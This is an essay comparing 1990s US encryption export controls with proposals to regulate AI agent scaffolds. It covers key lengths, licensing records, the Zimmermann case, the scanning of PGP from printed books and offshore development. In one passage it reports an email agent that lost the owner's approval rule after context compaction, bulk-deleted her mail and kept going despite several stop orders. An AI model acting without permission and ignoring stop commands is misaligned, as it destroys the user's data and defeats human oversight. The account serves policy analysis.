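# What the 1990s Fights over Encryption Exports Teach about Regulating AI Agent Software

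## Encryption software then and agent software now

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 2000 the US government generally required a licence to send strong encryption software abroad. Officials enforced the rule for years while programmers found ways around it and researchers challenged it in court, and the government eventually dropped most of it. In 2026 legislators and researchers are debating rules for the code and written instructions that turn an AI model into an agent. An agent runs in a loop and can take actions through tools, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Encryption software and agent software do very different jobs, but both consist largely of text that anyone can easily copy, so the encryption controls are an obvious precedent for any attempt to restrict agents.

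### Keys and key length

An encryption program combines a readable message, the plaintext, with a key to produce an unreadable version, the ciphertext. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). In a symmetric system, the same key turns the ciphertext back into plaintext. Someone without the key who knows of no flaw in the method has to try one key after another. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to a safe with a good combination lock, where a burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism can only keep dialling.

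A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so a search takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long on the same equipment. Blaze and colleagues estimated that $10,000 of programmable chips, at late-1995 prices, would find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average. Multiplying 12 minutes by 65,536 gives about 546 days, which agrees with their figure of a year and a half for a 56-bit key.

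US policy generally limited mass-market software for export to 40-bit keys, while the Data Encryption Standard, the government's own method for sensitive but unclassified data, used 56-bit keys. Software that vendors deliberately weakened to meet the limit is known as export-grade encryption. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time and 90 bits for new systems whose secrets had to last 20 years. Key length gave officials a number they could write into a rule, but Blaze and colleagues warned that it sets only an upper bound on security, since a badly designed method can fail however long its key.

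### Who wanted encryption kept at home, and who wanted to ship it

Intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and good encryption stops them. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling on the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the controls, quotes a declaration in which a State Department official made this case. The official wrote that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets deny the United States information vital to its security. The examples ranged from military traffic on battlefields and submarines to the messages of terrorists and drug smugglers.

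Few people in government seem to have expected to hold encryption back for good. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's study of US policy, found two main purposes behind the export controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption; senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run. The other was to monitor and influence the industry, since companies had to show the government in detail how a product worked before exporting it. If the purpose was delay, the eventual spread of strong encryption everywhere does not prove that the policy failed.

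Companies, by contrast, wanted strong encryption. The secrecy that frustrates an intelligence agency also protects bank transfers, business plans and medical records, all of which businesses were about to move onto the internet. Blaze and colleagues saw no practical or economic reason to build products with several strengths of encryption when one strong version would serve every customer. The National Research Council committee recommended that US policy encourage wide use of cryptography by individuals, businesses and government agencies.

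Cryptography researchers wanted to publish their work, which often meant releasing a program. Bernstein's program filled fewer than four printed pages. Programmers write source code, which trained people can read, in a language such as C. A compiler then translates it into object code, the form a computer executes. Cryptographers told the Ninth Circuit that source code let them state a method more precisely than English or general mathematics could, and that colleagues could then compile it and try to break the working program.

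Officials had a practical reason to distinguish source code from object code. Source code is easier to modify, so a foreign buyer could alter it or build it into something else. According to the National Research Council, when the State Department moved a software product to the more lenient of the government's two export lists, it usually moved only the object code and left the source code, which had identical functions, under the stricter rules.

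### What an export licence required

Export controls apply to a list of items. Anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad may need a licence, and officials decide whether the export would harm national security or foreign policy. Until the end of 1996, strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). President Clinton then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, showing software to a foreign national inside the United States could count as an export, known as a deemed export. So could posting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the poster took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The EAR exempted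 most other software once its author had made it publicly available, but not encryption software.

A researcher could need a licence to put a short program on a web page, and had little basis for predicting whether it would be granted. The test under the Commerce rules was whether an export was consistent with US national security and foreign policy interests, and the Ninth Circuit found no more specific guidance in the rules.

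### What turns a model into an agent

An AI language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It can write out a command to delete a file, but something else has to run the command. That something is the scaffold, also called a harness: the code and written instructions around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. With a step limit and a permission check written in, the loop looks roughly like this:

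```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + user_request
repeat up to max_steps:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply has no action:
        return reply
    if allowed(reply.action):
        result = run_tool(reply.action)
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    context = context + reply + result
    if too_long(context):
        context = summarise(context)
```

If a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file, the scaffold sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a command to print the file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. With the file's contents now in its context, the model can reply with an edit. The cycle ends when the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of another action. One request can lead to hundreds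 of actions, and each adds to the context. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold sometimes has to replace the history with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction.

A working scaffold contains more than the loop. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu 2026), a United Nations University report, divides agent systems into eight layers, one of which is the model. Six parts of the scaffold are worth separating for regulation.

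| Part | What it does | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Calls the model, passes on its actions, stops at a limit | Program code |
| Tools | Read files, run commands, search the web, send messages | Program code, with a written description for the model |
| Permissions | Block an action or make it wait for a person's approval | Code and settings, sometimes only a written instruction |
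| Memory | Stores the history and notes between sessions, and shortens them | Code and stored text |
| Prompts and skill files | Tell the model its task and how to do particular jobs | Ordinary language |
| Multi-agent coordination | Hands subtasks to other agents and limits their access | Code and written role descriptions |

Developers often build these parts with an orchestration framework, a reusable library such as LangGraph or CrewAI. Agent software consists of scaffolds and orchestration frameworks, not the model they call.

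Prompts and skill files have no close equivalent in the encryption dispute. A skill file might explain in plain English how to prepare a company's monthly accounts. Liu calls such a file "in operational effect, executable", even though no compiler translates it, because the model reads it and the scaffold lets the model act on it. To cover all agent software, a regulator would have to include some documents that look like office manuals.

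The model's ability to understand the context and pick a sensible next action comes from training and resides in its weights. The scaffold determines what input the model receives, which actions are open to it, whether a chosen action is carried out and when the run ends. Bolin notes that a user can point Codex at any service that accepts the same request format, so the scaffold can be on a laptop in one country and the model on a server in another. Performance depends on both, and the same model can score quite differently in different scaffolds.

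### Why some people want to regulate the scaffold

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was tidying her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people install on their own computers. By her account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, Yue had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Her real inbox was so much larger that it triggered compaction, and the shortened history no longer contained her instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue typed several orders to stop between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer to halt it by hand.

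The last line of the loop above erased a safety rule that existed only as a sentence in the context. A permission check in the code that blocked deletion until Yue clicked a button would still have worked after the compaction, even with the rule gone from the model's context. The incident is therefore a fair example of a scaffold failure, though the diagnosis is Yue's own and does not explain why the agent carried on after new orders to stop. Liu attributes that to an agent's pursuit of its goal overriding what its operator wants. The model may have disregarded the messages, or the scaffold may have been slow to deliver them.

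Liu concludes from such failures that an official who approves a model may also unknowingly approve whatever tools and permissions somebody later adds to it, because existing rules mostly address models, or "AI systems" as a whole. Liu wants regulators to ask separately which model an organisation uses and under what conditions the model may act. Some governments have begun to move in this direction. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, describes a US bill for federal standards on how organisations track their agents and revoke their access. Chinese policy guidelines of May 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for stronger security management of model access and extension tools. Other legislators focus on the model and its developer. Politico (2026) reported on a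 House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models.

All of these proposals concern how people run AI systems, whereas an export control would restrict who may have the software. It would not have protected Yue's inbox. It makes sense only if the aim is to keep capable agents away from certain people or countries that would struggle to write or obtain a scaffold.

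### What might carry over

Agent software closely resembles encryption software in how easily it can be copied. Ten of the fourteen agent systems that Liu tabulates have open-source licences. Liu lists Codex as closed, but Bolin links to a public repository of its source code, which would make eleven. Anyone with an internet connection could already have downloaded these systems before a licensing rule introduced now took effect. Such a rule could also restrict software that protects people. Strong encryption protected its users, and a good scaffold contains the permission checks and records that keep an agent under control, so limiting distribution would hold back protective features along with dangerous ones.

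Unlike a scaffold, an encryption program did its whole job on the user's own computer, and once a copy was abroad, its owner needed nothing further from the United States. A scaffold needs a model at every step of its loop. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, but it has no such control over a user who has a capable model on a local machine. Officials could also measure the strength of encryption by key length and set a limit at 40 bits. Nobody has an equivalent measure for scaffolds, and a programmer can write a basic scaffold in a dozen lines of code.

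So we can't settle much just by counting the encryption controls' successes and failures. We also have to ask whether each result came from the ease of copying text, the breadth of the rules, the existence of foreign suppliers, or something peculiar to encryption, and which of those features carry over to agent software.

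## Official records: how the encryption rules were applied

Between 1990 and 1998, US officials controlled encryption exports mainly through paperwork. Companies asked for permission and negotiated with officials over their products, and most of the applications they then filed succeeded. Criminal law played a very small part. As a result, the official files contain a lot of detail about companies that applied for licences and almost nothing about people who put a program on the internet without applying.

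### Getting a licence from the State Department

A vendor first had to find out whether its product was on the munitions list, since every export of a listed product needed the State Department's approval. A vendor hoping for easier treatment could file a "commodity jurisdiction" request, asking State to rule that the product belonged on the Commerce Department's list instead. According to the National Research Council's chapter *Export Controls* (1996), the government reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once, with a 120-day limit. State had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence, and vendors could not appeal to an independent body.

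The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged whether an export would harm national security. Vendors usually talked to the agency long before they applied for a licence, and negotiated changes to the product. The NSA would not promise a licence for a product that did not exist yet. The reasons for a refusal could be classified, so the vendor might never learn them. Officials reported that decisions took a few weeks, but they counted from the formal application, after most of the questions had been settled. One US company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts expected approval to be a formality, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

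The State Department also delayed exports for reasons of its own. When a US bank wanted encryption software for a branch in China, the department delayed the licence because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The law classed the software as a munition, even though it would have protected an American company.

A licence named the foreign recipient and the permitted uses, and the exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract. Some exports faced fewer restrictions. Products meant only for banking transactions could use keys of any length, and products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering went to the Commerce list automatically. Foreign offices of American firms could usually get strong encryption too, but that practice was not in the regulations, and vendors could not always tell which customers qualified.

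Individuals had to follow the same procedure without a legal department to help them. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption method. According to the Ninth Circuit, the department replied that he needed one for the source code, for a set of instructions in English and for an academic paper about the method. A long exchange of letters did not settle what the rules covered. The department dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after Bernstein had sued.

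### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

In July 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the NSA that gave vendors of mass-market software rules they could follow in advance. State had been moving some mass-market products to the Commerce list case by case since 1990, so Reason's *Code Words* (1992) goes a little far in describing the earlier regime as effectively a ban on American encryption exports.

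To qualify, a program had to use RC2 or RC4, two encryption methods owned by the company RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. According to the National Research Council, a program that used public-key encryption to exchange keys could use a modulus of at most 512 bits for that part. The modulus is the large number on which such a system's security depends. The program also had to prevent users from altering the encryption or the handling of keys. State then ran what it called a vector test. It sent the vendor test data and a random key, the vendor encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, and State compared this with the known correct answer. If the two matched, the product moved to the Commerce list automatically. State published these conditions in a departmental newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

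The National Research Council committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported doubts about the limit from the start. RSA itself estimated that a computer running 100 million instructions per second could break a 40-bit RC4 message in a year. An executive at the computer maker NeXT expected a few hundred of its workstations to do it in a day. NeXT had developed a stronger system, which had little chance of export under the agreement. Three years later, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message protected by Netscape's software in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, but the limit did not change.

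A vector test works because an encryption method has one correct output for a given key and input. A scaffold has no single correct output to test against, because its behavior depends on the model it calls and on what its tools return. The ban on alteration would fit agent software just as badly. Developers use orchestration frameworks because they can change them and add their own parts, so a fast route modeled on the 1992 one would exclude most agent software.

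### How Netscape, Microsoft and Lotus complied

Large software companies made about half their sales abroad, so they could not ignore the rules. Writing a second version of a product cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting both versions was expensive. Many companies therefore sold everyone a single version with weak encryption.

Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The boxed version, for the United States and Canada, supported 128-bit keys. People abroad could download the internet version, so Netscape limited its encryption to the strength allowed for export. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient, and got weak encryption that the law did not require them to have. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council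 committee expected many not to bother. The FBI acknowledged in testimony to the committee that export controls might well have slowed the sale of encryption inside the United States.

Lotus offered foreign customers a longer key by giving the NSA part of it. Notes, its program for sharing documents and messages within an organisation, depended on encryption for its commercial appeal. In the international edition of Notes 4, announced in January 1996, each message had a 64-bit key. The program encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result to the message. The agency therefore had 40 bits left to search, the same as for any other export product. Anyone else had to search all 64, which takes 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as long. Lotus protected these customers better against criminals and competitors, but only by giving an advantage to the NSA, which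 to them was a foreign intelligence service.

The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over some products that contained no encryption at all. Officials treated a program as a munition if it had a socket, an interface where users could plug in their own encryption, although the regulations did not mention such products. One large vendor told the National Research Council that it avoided building software in separate modules because even an internal connection between them might lead officials to refuse it a licence. Microsoft eventually won approval for its encryption interface.

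This is probably the closest precedent in the files for orchestration frameworks. Officials could argue that a framework has the capabilities of whatever model a user plugs into it. The National Research Council committee saw the difficulty with this approach in the 1990s, when programmers were starting to write general-purpose interfaces that could accept almost any module. It was hard to justify refusing a licence just because one of those modules might be for encryption. Agent frameworks are just as general, since an agent can use the same tool interface to attack a network or update a spreadsheet.

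Some of the strongest effects of the rules never led to a licence application. One company expected trouble and removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including identity checks that it could have exported freely. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a widely used program for verifying users on a network, stripped out the encryption code and every call to it. Small firms were the most likely to leave encryption out. Several companies criticised the system to the committee only in confidence, because they feared officials would hold it against their next application. Licensing files therefore don't show how many products were never built, and the lack of public complaint in them is poor evidence that vendors were content.

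### The Zimmermann investigation

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people encrypt email to people they had never met. He meant to distribute it on diskettes, but in June 1991 somebody posted it to USENET, a worldwide network of discussion groups, where people outside the United States could copy it. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann had told users not to take PGP abroad and always denied putting it on the internet himself. In The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, his lawyer Philip Dubois described the release as a political statement and said Zimmermann gave the program to friends and wanted them to pass it around.

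By 1993 federal prosecutors in San Jose, California, had made Zimmermann the target of a criminal investigation. That September a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether prosecutors may bring charges, demanded documents from two software companies. Arthur reported in The Independent that Zimmermann faced up to 51 months in prison. Zimmermann spent more than two years under this threat, while PGP became one of the most widely used programs for secure email.

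On 11 January 1996 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (1996) announced that it had closed the investigation and would not prosecute "any individuals" over the posting, so the decision covered whoever had uploaded PGP as well as its author. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, published the letter he had received from the prosecutor, William Keane. Keane gave no reason for the decision in the letter. He gave reporters no reason either, according to remarks collected by McCullagh (1996) in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*. He told them that the decision shouldn't be read as meaning anything, and added, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

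Others offered their own explanations. In the Associated Press' *AP story on PGP* (1996), Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center hoped that the government was rethinking its policy. Garfinkel suspected that prosecutors wanted to avoid the publicity of a trial while keeping everyone else scared. The law may also have been a problem, because it was unclear who had exported a program when one person uploaded it to an American computer and somebody abroad downloaded it. The National Research Council committee looked for a formal answer and found none. The closest thing to one was a 1994 letter from State to a lawyer, which appeared to allow posting on a computer that admitted only users in the United States and Canada, or in a directory whose name changed every few minutes. A prosecutor would have had trouble building a criminal case on that letter, but we can only guess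 whether this is why Keane dropped the case.

The National Research Council gave a plausible explanation of why officials cared about PGP. Two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not harm American intelligence, but 20 million might. The regulations contained nothing about the number of users, so officials relied on the general ban on unlicensed exports, and the result looked like harassment of a man who had given away software.

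### The move to the Commerce Department in December 1996

Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), set the terms on which civilian encryption would leave the munitions list. The Commerce Department put it into effect on 30 December with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Vendors had wanted the move for years, and they gained some deadlines. The bureau told exporters to expect a decision in 40 days, and officials had to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90. The President had no deadline for deciding a referred application.

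Clinton withheld much of what made the Commerce list attractive. Officials normally had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere, but Clinton made this optional for encryption. He said that an export could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad, and that the evidence was too secret for a court. He also gave the Justice Department a vote on the committees that reviewed licences, alongside the State and Defense departments. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* said this gave the FBI and the NSA an effective veto. That is a judgement about how the committees would work in practice, since the order itself provides only for review and votes.

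Exporters could now get mass-market software with 40-bit keys through a one-time review in seven days. After a similar review, companies could export products with keys of any length if they had key recovery, a design that lets a third party obtain the key for the government. Until the end of 1998, a company could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if it filed a plan to develop or market products that had it. The bureau checked progress every six months before renewing permission. In the Federal Register (1996), it estimated that a plan would take 40 hours to write and each progress report eight hours. Other products went through case-by-case review.

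The government was using export permission to change what companies built. According to *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, the bureau's report to September 1997, forty companies had filed plans. The bureau had approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight companies had requested review of an actual key-recovery product. In September 1998 the administration announced that it would stop requiring the plans.

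The Commerce rules also treated encryption differently from almost all other software.

| Situation | Most software | Encryption software after December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Author publishes it free online | Outside the rules | Controlled, and the posting itself could be an export |
| It comes from open university research or teaching | Outside the rules | Controlled |
| A foreign product contains a little of it | Exempt below a set share | No minimum share |
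| Foreign companies sell an equivalent | Officials had to consider this | Officials could disregard it |
| Source code appears in a printed book | Outside the rules | Outside the rules, but the same code on a disk was controlled |

The standard precaution against foreign downloads was to check the address of every computer that requested a copy, warn the user about the export rules and get an acknowledgement. The bureau could approve other precautions in writing. An author could no longer argue, as Zimmermann might have, that the offence was undefined.

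People ridiculed the distinction between paper and disk, and PGP's supporters soon used it to send the program's code abroad in printed books. The State Department had already drawn the same line for a cryptography textbook and its accompanying diskette. The National Research Council committee saw some logic in this, since typing in the code takes work and introduces mistakes, and export controls depend on several such obstacles. The bureau was worried enough about scanners to reserve the right to control printed code as well. Printing would be almost no obstacle for agent software, because a model can read a skill file from a photograph of the page.

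### Approvals, refusals and penalties

The bureau published two sets of licensing figures for the period after the transfer. The second is in *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, its report for fiscal 1998.

| Period | Applications | Approved | Refused | Returned without action | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1996 to 30 September 1997 | 1,488 | 1,075 | 20 | 97 | 296 |
| Fiscal year 1998 | 1,753 | 1,575 | 13 | 165 | 0 |

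Officials refused 33 applications and approved 2,650, or about one refusal for every 80 approvals. In the first period, refused applications averaged $55,000, compared with about $3.1 million for approved ones. In fiscal 1998, officials returned applications worth $378 million without a decision and denied applications worth about $2 million.

These figures make the system look generous because they leave out exports for which nobody sought approval. Vendors had already told the National Research Council that this explained similar figures under the State Department, since they did not apply when preliminary talks indicated that they would be refused. Some foreign customers expected a long wait and never approached an American company. The approval rate describes exports that officials and vendors had already found a way to agree on, so a 99 per cent approval rate for agent software would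 not show that a licensing rule placed little burden on vendors.

For 1990 to 1998, these records document one criminal investigation of a software author, one finding of a violation, and no prosecutions or fines. The bureau said in both reports that it could enforce the controls effectively, but it listed no fines or prosecutions. The National Research Council's long review of the system describes no conviction for exporting encryption software, and the investigation of Zimmermann ended without charges. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that State had found a person named Demberger in violation of ITAR for posting an encryption program on the internet, but it mentioned no penalty.

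In 2014 BIS, as the bureau is now called, announced a $750,000 civil penalty against Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary, for exporting encryption software without the required licences. Wind River had reported the exports itself. Its business, like those of Netscape and Microsoft, depended on staying on good terms with the licensing office. Zimmermann had no such business, and neither do many people who publish agent software today. A licensing rule would probably work quickly on a company like OpenAI, but with a volunteer who maintains a popular framework, the government would have to rely on threats of prosecution, which it never carried out in the 1990s.

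An absence of penalties could mean that people obeyed the rules or that officials did not catch those who broke them. Violations were hard to detect, because a diskette with an encryption program on it looks like any other, and a copy sent over a telephone line does not go through customs. The National Research Council found that officials generally did not enforce the related rules on sharing technical information about encryption, because they were too difficult to enforce. By the time Keane closed his investigation, people all over the world could get PGP from the internet, and no licensing file records how their copies left the United States.

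## Accounts of evasion: books, foreign developers and downloads

Most of what we know about how encryption software got out of the United States comes from mailing-list messages, project web pages and later memoirs by the people who got it out. Nearly all of these accounts describe successful attempts, since people who tried and gave up rarely wrote about it. People who smuggled out disks also had good reason to keep quiet. Messages from the time are generally more reliable than the memoirs, especially on routine details such as how long the proofreading took.

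### Printing PGP

PGP's supporters were already using the distinction between printed code and code on a disk before the Commerce Department wrote it into its rules in December 1996. Diffie and Landau (2005) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that MIT Press had published the program's source code in a typeface suited to optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page back into text. The government did not challenge the book.

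In June 1997 PGP Inc. published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes with more than 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian who ran the international PGP website, organised volunteers in Europe to scan and correct it. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, according to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). One volunteer, Mark Grant, wrote in July 1997 that 100 pages had taken him about twelve hours of "mind-numbing work", mostly to get the spaces and tabs right. At that rate 6,000 pages would take 720 hours, so a total of 1,000 hours including scanning is plausible. About 20 people finished the last damaged pages at a Dutch hackers' festival in August and uploaded the result.

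Europeans could already get PGP 5.0 while the volunteers were still working. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy was on a server in the Netherlands, presumably after an illegal export. The volunteers' 1,000 hours of work gave people outside the United States a version that had been supplied legally.

The next version took far less work. Camphausen (1998), in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, published a reply from Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University, who had done the job with Schumacher over the Christmas holidays. They corrected 5,000 pages in about 100 hours, or just over a minute a page, compared with ten minutes a page for PGP 5.0. A sheet feeder helped with the scanning, but Nijssen mainly credited the new books. PGP Inc. had printed tabs and repeated spaces as visible symbols and supplied a program to repair common scanning errors. For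 the hardest file, Nijssen rescanned every page that contained an error, which cut the number needing correction by hand from 217 to six.

Hoffman (2020), who was PGP Inc.'s head of business development during the 1997 export, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* secretly packing the books in a FedEx box and handing it to Lucky Green. Green was one of the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who campaigned for encryption. The Commerce Department investigated, but dropped the matter after its lawyers agreed that selling a book was legal. Schumacher, however, said at the time that PGP Inc. had "no part in this". Perhaps Schumacher did not know about the box, or the volunteers worked from other copies.

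Hoffman also says that control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department a few months after the books left, but it had moved about six months before. The mistake makes the plan sound more daring than it was, because the exemption for printed code was already in force. According to a later message on the Linux kernel mailing list, PGP Inc. had printed the exemption on the books' covers.

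### Writing the code abroad

A programmer in another country who wrote an encryption program from published descriptions exported nothing from the United States, and local law often let the programmer export the program. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* records that COCOM, which coordinated Western allies' export controls during the Cold War, decided in 1991 to lift controls on mass-market and public-domain encryption software. Most members followed the decision, but the United States kept its own rules.

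The most influential of these programs was SSLeay, written by Eric Young, an Australian. It was a free library for SSL, the method that browsers and websites use to encrypt their connections. Young announced in August 1995 that he had written all the code from publicly available material, mostly outside working hours, and that it worked with Netscape's browsers and servers. His colleague Tim Hudson built it into other internet programs. SSL relied on RSA's method, which was patented only in the United States, so Young could give the library away everywhere else. When Young and Hudson took jobs with RSA in 1998, volunteers continued the work under the name OpenSSL, according to the project's own history (OpenSSL, 2018).

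American companies could hire foreign programmers too. C2Net used a development team outside the country to build Stronghold, a web server with strong encryption that it sold worldwide. Katz (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Roberta Katz*, complained to Congress on behalf of Netscape and two trade associations that "Stronghold in the U.K." could sell 128-bit encryption abroad while American companies could not. One of the foreign competitors she cited was therefore an American company that had moved its programming offshore.

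RSA asked for permission instead. It set up an Australian subsidiary around Young and Hudson, and the Commerce Department accepted the arrangement on condition that no American technology or staff went into the product, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999). *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999) describes how hard it was to prove that the condition had been met. Someone had posted the RC4 encryption method anonymously on the internet, but officials could not tell whether the poster was American. Young therefore rewrote RC4 from published conference papers, and RSA's engineers had to produce their original code to show that the two versions differed. The process took months. McLellan was a paid consultant to RSA's parent company and had the story second-hand, but the Commerce Department's condition makes it plausible.

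Developers in Australia also faced some legal risk. In June 1998 a senior defence official suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under a law on weapons of mass destruction. A government minister then praised the country's "generous" encryption policy, and no prosecution seems to have followed.

Free software projects usually had no lawyers to negotiate for them, and some kept Americans away from the encryption code. *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999) notes that OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Calgary, Canada, did all its cryptographic work in countries without restrictive laws. The project's web page asked non-American cryptographers for help.

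FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic automatically between computers running Linux, went further. Its founder, John Gilmore, was an American, but FreeS/WAN's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* barred US citizens and residents from contributing even small bug fixes. They could only report bugs and join discussions on the public mailing list. The project feared that a single American contribution might bring the whole program under US export law. This fear was reasonable because the controls also covered foreign software containing American encryption code, as Hecker (2000) explains in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*. Even an entirely foreign program became subject to the rules once somebody brought it into the United States, and sending it out again required permission.

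Users wanted FreeS/WAN's code in the main version of Linux, but Packt's *the history of openswan* reports that Linus Torvalds, who maintains the core of Linux, would not accept code that came with political restrictions such as the ban. FreeS/WAN was also well behind schedule. Gilmore had hoped to protect 5 per cent of internet traffic by the end of 1996 (*Securing the Internet against Wiretapping*, 1999), but the first full release came in April 1999, and administrators had to configure it by hand for every connection. Gilmore blamed unfinished technical standards for this, not the export rules.

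A basic agent scaffold takes far less skill to write than SSLeay did, so foreign developers could quickly replace American agent software. The harm to shared projects might well recur, because many open-source agent frameworks take code from contributors in several countries, and a rule like the one for encryption would give them a reason to turn Americans away.

### Download forms and add-ons

MIT distributed PGP online to Americans who agreed to obey the export laws, and tried to block requests from abroad. Netscape had to ask users for more information when it put its 128-bit browser online in July 1996. Jeff Weinstein, a Netscape engineer, told the cypherpunks that the State Department had approved a form requiring a name, postal address, email address and telephone number. Netscape kept the answers in case investigators wanted them, and warned users that giving a false answer broke the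 arms export rules.

The server refused at least one request because of an honest mistake. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, had entered a New York area code with his Cleveland address, though he eventually got the browser. Lucky Green replied that the American version was already on the usual foreign download sites and suggested getting it there next time. Whoever put it there had broken the law, but one such person could supply everyone else and needed no particular skill to do it.

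Foreign programmers also found ways to strengthen the weak encryption in the browser that Netscape could legally export. The browser already contained code for 128-bit encryption, which Netscape had restricted, and a small program could unlock it. An Israeli company announced one such program in November 1996, in a press release that Farber (1996) forwarded in *Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape*. Farrell McKay, an Australian, wrote another, called Fortify. In 1998 Netscape published most of its browser's source code with the encryption removed. By McLellan's account, Young and Hudson led a team that put full-strength encryption back overnight.

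Diffie and Landau saw published source code as a general problem for export controls. If a company publishes its code without the controlled part, programmers abroad can add their own far more easily than they could to a closed product. A government that allowed agent frameworks but restricted a particular tool or memory system would face the same problem.

### RSA on a T-shirt

Some people broke the export rules, or appeared to, mainly to make the rules look silly. On 9 March 1995, Adam Back, a British cryptographer, posted the RSA encryption method as five lines of Perl, a programming language. He and others soon cut it to three, short enough for the signature at the bottom of an email. Back estimated in *Please use this sig* that hundreds of Americans had sent the code abroad by email or USENET. In *RSA T-shirt* (Merriman 1995), another protester used one of 713 pieces of PGP as a message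 signature and invited readers to take the others.

Two sellers put the Perl program on T-shirts. One had shipped more than 350 by August 1995, according to Henson's *Over 350 RSA/Perl 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped* (1995). The other, Joel Furr, charged $12.36 for a version with a bar code, which Merriman managed to scan with a hand-held reader. Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, wore a shirt in his residence, where half the residents were non-Americans. He asked the cypherpunks whether this counted as an illegal export, but nobody seemed sure.

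*CJR for perl-RSA t-shirt* (Levien, 1995) is a draft commodity jurisdiction request to remove the perl-RSA T-shirt from the munitions list. It described the shirt as "machine readable as well as machine washable" and said it offered no ballistic protection. It is not clear that the State Department ever ruled on the request.

Henson nevertheless advertised the shirt as already classified as a munition by the government, and people still repeat this claim. *RSA munitions T-shirt* (Cook, 2026), for instance, presents it as fact. In the narrower decision that Back describes, officials told Junger in writing that it was illegal to export the three-line program in electronic form. By then the rules exempted books and "other printed material", and the second category might have covered a shirt.

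Back's program was short because it passed the arithmetic to dc, a calculator program already present on most Unix computers. A scaffold can be short because it relies on a model in a similar way, although a capable model is much harder to obtain than dc was.

### Who got strong encryption, and who did not

The methods differed a good deal in cost and in the people they helped.

| Method | What it needed | Legal under US rules? | Who benefited |
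|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and scanning | A willing publisher and up to 1,000 hours of dull work | Yes | PGP users who wanted a legal copy |
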